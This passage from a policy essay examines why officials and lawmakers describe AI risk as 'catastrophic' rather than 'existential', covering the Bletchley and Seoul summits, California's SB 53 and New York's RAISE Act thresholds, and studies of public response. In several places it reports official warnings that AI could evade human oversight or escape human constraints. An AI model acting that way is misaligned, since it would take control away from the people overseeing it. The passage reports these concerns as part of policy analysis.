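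Neither the Bloomberg report nor the Declaration records who asked for the change. The most likely reason, inferred from the two texts, is that nearly 30 governments had to agree, and any of them could have refused to sign a sentence it found far-fetched. This explains the missing clause better than it explains "catastrophic", which the British chose before they circulated the draft, though they may well have had the other governments in mind. Not all the pressure was toward milder language. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the EU wanted the agreement to match its own legislation, including its attention to loss of control.

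### Too timid, or too speculative

In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor worried about extinction observed that the text did not mention AI takeover or everyone's death, and graded the wording "maybe B+". The contributor was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that had signed, though a blunter text might have had fewer signatures. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* also reported calls for more specific wording.

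Other critics thought the summit was already too preoccupied with catastrophe. Experts told Computer Weekly that speculative dangers were getting more attention than AI's existing harms. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point in a speech in London on November 1, the day the summit opened. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, but said that other threats were already causing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential". One of her examples was an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

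Harris had moved "existential" from the global scale in Bostrom's scheme to the personal one. That makes the word less useful for telling risks apart, because almost any ruinous event is existential for somebody. But her argument about priorities does not depend on the word. The Declaration partly addresses that argument by calling fairness, bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important", although its agenda for future work is about frontier AI. The GO-Science paper had also accepted part of the argument. It said that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that tackling today's risks would help prepare for some later ones.

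### After Bletchley

The later summits dropped "safety" from their names. At the next one, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign the ministerial statement. The ministers wrote of "severe" risks, a milder word than "catastrophic", but they were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They named AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, and they planned to work out thresholds for severe risk.

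Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025. Its closing statement had "inclusive and sustainable" AI in the title, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. New Delhi followed with an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

Britain also changed its vocabulary at home, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* still lists loss of control among the risks that publicly funded research is meant to reduce.

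In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said he would choose his words about AI carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but the House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that future AI systems "may evade human oversight and control".

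## Why officials prefer the broader word, and what it costs

None of the officials who drafted these texts appears to have explained in public why they wrote "catastrophic" rather than "existential". Sunak and McCallum, the head of MI5, said they wanted to avoid alarming people, but both were explaining their tone rather than a choice between the two words. The need for agreement among nearly 30 governments may have shaped the Bletchley Declaration, but it cannot explain the wording of an act that two American senators introduced. RAND argued for a broad category almost two years after Congress passed that act. Other possible explanations are the word's credibility inside government, the needs of legal drafting, the logic of cost-benefit analysis and the public's response to warnings of extinction.

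### Credibility inside government

Some policymakers discussed the vocabulary anonymously before the public argument about AI and extinction began. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held from late 2019 through 2020, with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups.

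One participant said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that policymakers who work on reducing risk would find it "too far out". This participant thought "tail end risk mitigation" was closer to the language those policymakers already used. Another, who had left the civil service for a nongovernmental organization, hoped that in three to five years someone could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without seeming like a "doomsday prepper".

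So in 2020 even "catastrophic" could make an official sound extreme. Credibility can explain why officials later preferred it only if the word became respectable faster than "existential" did. That may have happened, but Congress put both terms into law in 2022, about when the former civil servant had hoped to use them.

The interviews also suggest why a dull phrase can be useful. A UN specialist in health security said that if a health ministry asked the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury would want to know what that meant and what the return would be, and the ministry would have no standard definition to offer. An official asking for money to prevent existential risk would presumably have an even harder time. Another interviewee had helped a congressional staffer change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research relevant to catastrophic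 risk. The interviewee said the staffer's boss, a member of Congress, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

Sixteen interviews cannot show what officials in general think, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim otherwise. They found participants through trusted contacts and further introductions, and some participants did not work directly on catastrophic threats. The remark about frightened leaders is also secondhand. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT and the CAIS statement. Von der Leyen and Sunak both later said "extinction" in major speeches, with no obvious damage to their standing. But both were quoting experts, and a political leader can probably take more risks with language than a civil servant asking for a budget.

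### Laws need a threshold

A law that imposes duties on companies has to make clear when those duties apply. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, does this with numbers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

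- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. An incident also qualifies if the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

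*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the threshold for harm to people as "more than 50 deaths" in its synopsis. But the threshold also counts serious injuries, so an incident in which nobody died could qualify.

Large developers must publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company's lawyers can apply thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but they would struggle to apply Bostrom's "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A reporting rule also couldn't work if its threshold were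 human extinction, because no one would survive to file the report.

Legislators in California and New York changed both the numbers and the terms as they went along.

| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
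| New York's RAISE Act, original | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The higher California figure comes from an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most of the later amendments narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but halving this figure widened it. The committee did not include the halving in its list of the main changes. New York originally used a "critical harm" standard, described in the National Law Review. It has since adopted California's term and definition, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

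Members of Congress have mostly copied the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, largely follows it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's provisions on frontier AI became the core of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. That bill therefore probably began with much the same definition. The European Union's approach is broader. It includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS.

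Thresholds explain why these laws do not use extinction as a trigger. They do not explain the wording of the earlier texts, because neither the 2022 act nor the Bletchley Declaration sets a numerical threshold. They also do not explain the choice of the word "catastrophic", since New York attached similar figures to "critical harm".

Bostrom and Cirkovic thought an earthquake that killed 10,000 people was too small to be a global catastrophe. California's threshold is about 200 times lower, so "catastrophic" now covers everything from 51 serious injuries to the death of nearly everyone on Earth. But the definition is also too narrow in some ways. It requires a single incident, so it fits badly with the slow damage that RAND thought AI might do. It would also miss a gradual, permanent loss of human control that caused no casualties, although the legislature's findings list loss of control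 among the catastrophic risks.

A national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), objected to this kind of confusion before California passed its law. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers asked AI companies, officials and journalists to differentiate clearly between "catastrophic" and "existential" risks. They proposed to classify crises by how well states can respond:

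- Emergencies need a local response, and disasters a regional one.
- Catastrophes need the highest level of state response, and their effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged.
- Existential events threaten to overwhelm every state, and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

On this scale, an incident that injured 51 people would usually be an emergency or a disaster. The same event could be a disaster in a rich country and a catastrophe in a poor one, which is a weakness of the scale. The scale also has no obvious category for a stable society that has permanently lost control to AI.

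Drexel and Withers described catastrophic risks as less speculative and more relevant in the near term than existential ones, and worried that "cantankerous" debates about existential risk were distracting attention from them. They also warned security officials against fixating on worst cases and neglecting to develop the technology. Their argument is some of the best evidence that the word "existential" was a disadvantage in national security circles, although they were outside analysts and did not draft any law.

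### Prevention without counting future generations

Governments can also justify preventing catastrophes without taking a position on the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. They reject basing the case on the number of possible future people, because that would require extreme sacrifices that a democratic government could not impose.

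Suppose a program reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans by one in 100,000. On average, it would save 3,400 lives. At $10 million each, roughly the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, the program would be worth about $34 billion, without counting anyone not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on such calculations would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave great weight to future people. If they are right, officials lose very little by writing "catastrophic" rather than "existential".

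The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason to think that extinction is different from other catastrophes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth might stay habitable for another billion. Measured only by present deaths, the second war would be about 1 percent worse, since it would kill 80 million more of the 8 billion people now alive.

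Most people may not share Parfit's view. Nathan and Hyams cite research by Schubert and colleagues suggesting that the public does not regard the end of humankind as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes. That might make officials more comfortable with a single category for both, but it does not show that Parfit was wrong.

The disagreement matters when a government can afford only one of two programs. Suppose the first would save 100 million people in a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening, or 1 million lives on average. The second would remove a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, or 800,000 lives on average. Cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people favors the first, while Parfit would favor the second by a wide margin. Both programs reduce "catastrophic" risk, so a budget that used only that word would not show the choice between them.

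The broader word could also hide the difference between prevention and recovery planning, even though recovery planning doesn't help against extinction. Refuges are a partial exception. A well-stocked shelter for a few thousand people would save very few lives for its cost, but those people might keep humanity from dying out.

Officials show little sign of having chosen their words by this reasoning. Cost-benefit analysis requires at least a rough probability, and RAND called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Shulman and Thornley defend the broader category well, but they give no evidence of why officials adopted it.

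### How the public responds

Officials may also expect warnings of extinction to fail to persuade. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

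Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The middling result for weapons slightly supports officials' preference for the broader word, because governments often use such weapons as examples of catastrophic harm. But the researchers did not test "catastrophic" against "existential", and they think campaigns about catastrophic risk fail too. They work for campaign and policy organizations and wanted to know what would mobilize voters, which may not be what legislators or diplomats need from a text.

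The method also ranks messages only against one another, so last place does not mean people reject the idea. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the CAIS statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People may well agree that extinction deserves attention and still care more about their jobs when they have to choose.

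Another worry, raised by critics of the Bletchley summit, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely various outcomes of AI were and how much each would matter.

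The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

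Hoes and Gilardi use "catastrophic" and "existential" almost interchangeably, so their results don't show which word works better. They also measured responses to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

Neither the message test nor the Zurich experiments studied officials, so their findings may not carry over to governments, and both came too late to influence the texts of 2022 and 2023. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Zurich results do not show whether talk of existential risk affects funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of distraction largely unsupported by the political evidence. Still, an institution has less room for competing worries than a survey respondent does. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees compared lawmakers to "single parents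 with three jobs", who have little time for anything but the next problem.

### Officials who do speak of survival

The preference for "catastrophic" has weakened in places. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay creates no legal duties, but Qiushi is authoritative and unlikely to publish language that the party considers eccentric.

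Some American politicians have become blunter too. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. Like von der Leyen and Sunak, he was passing on other people's warnings, but he has gone further than they did in acting on them. His MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.

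Three days after Schiff's post, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports. They were more confident that the risks were catastrophic than that they were existential, which is roughly the distinction CNAS had asked for.

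Officials can propose strong policy without using strong language. In November 2026 three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their announcement contains neither "catastrophic" nor "existential", and refers instead to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), rated the proposal the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and, in effect, ban fully automated AI research, which the Qiushi essay describes as a possible threat to human survival.
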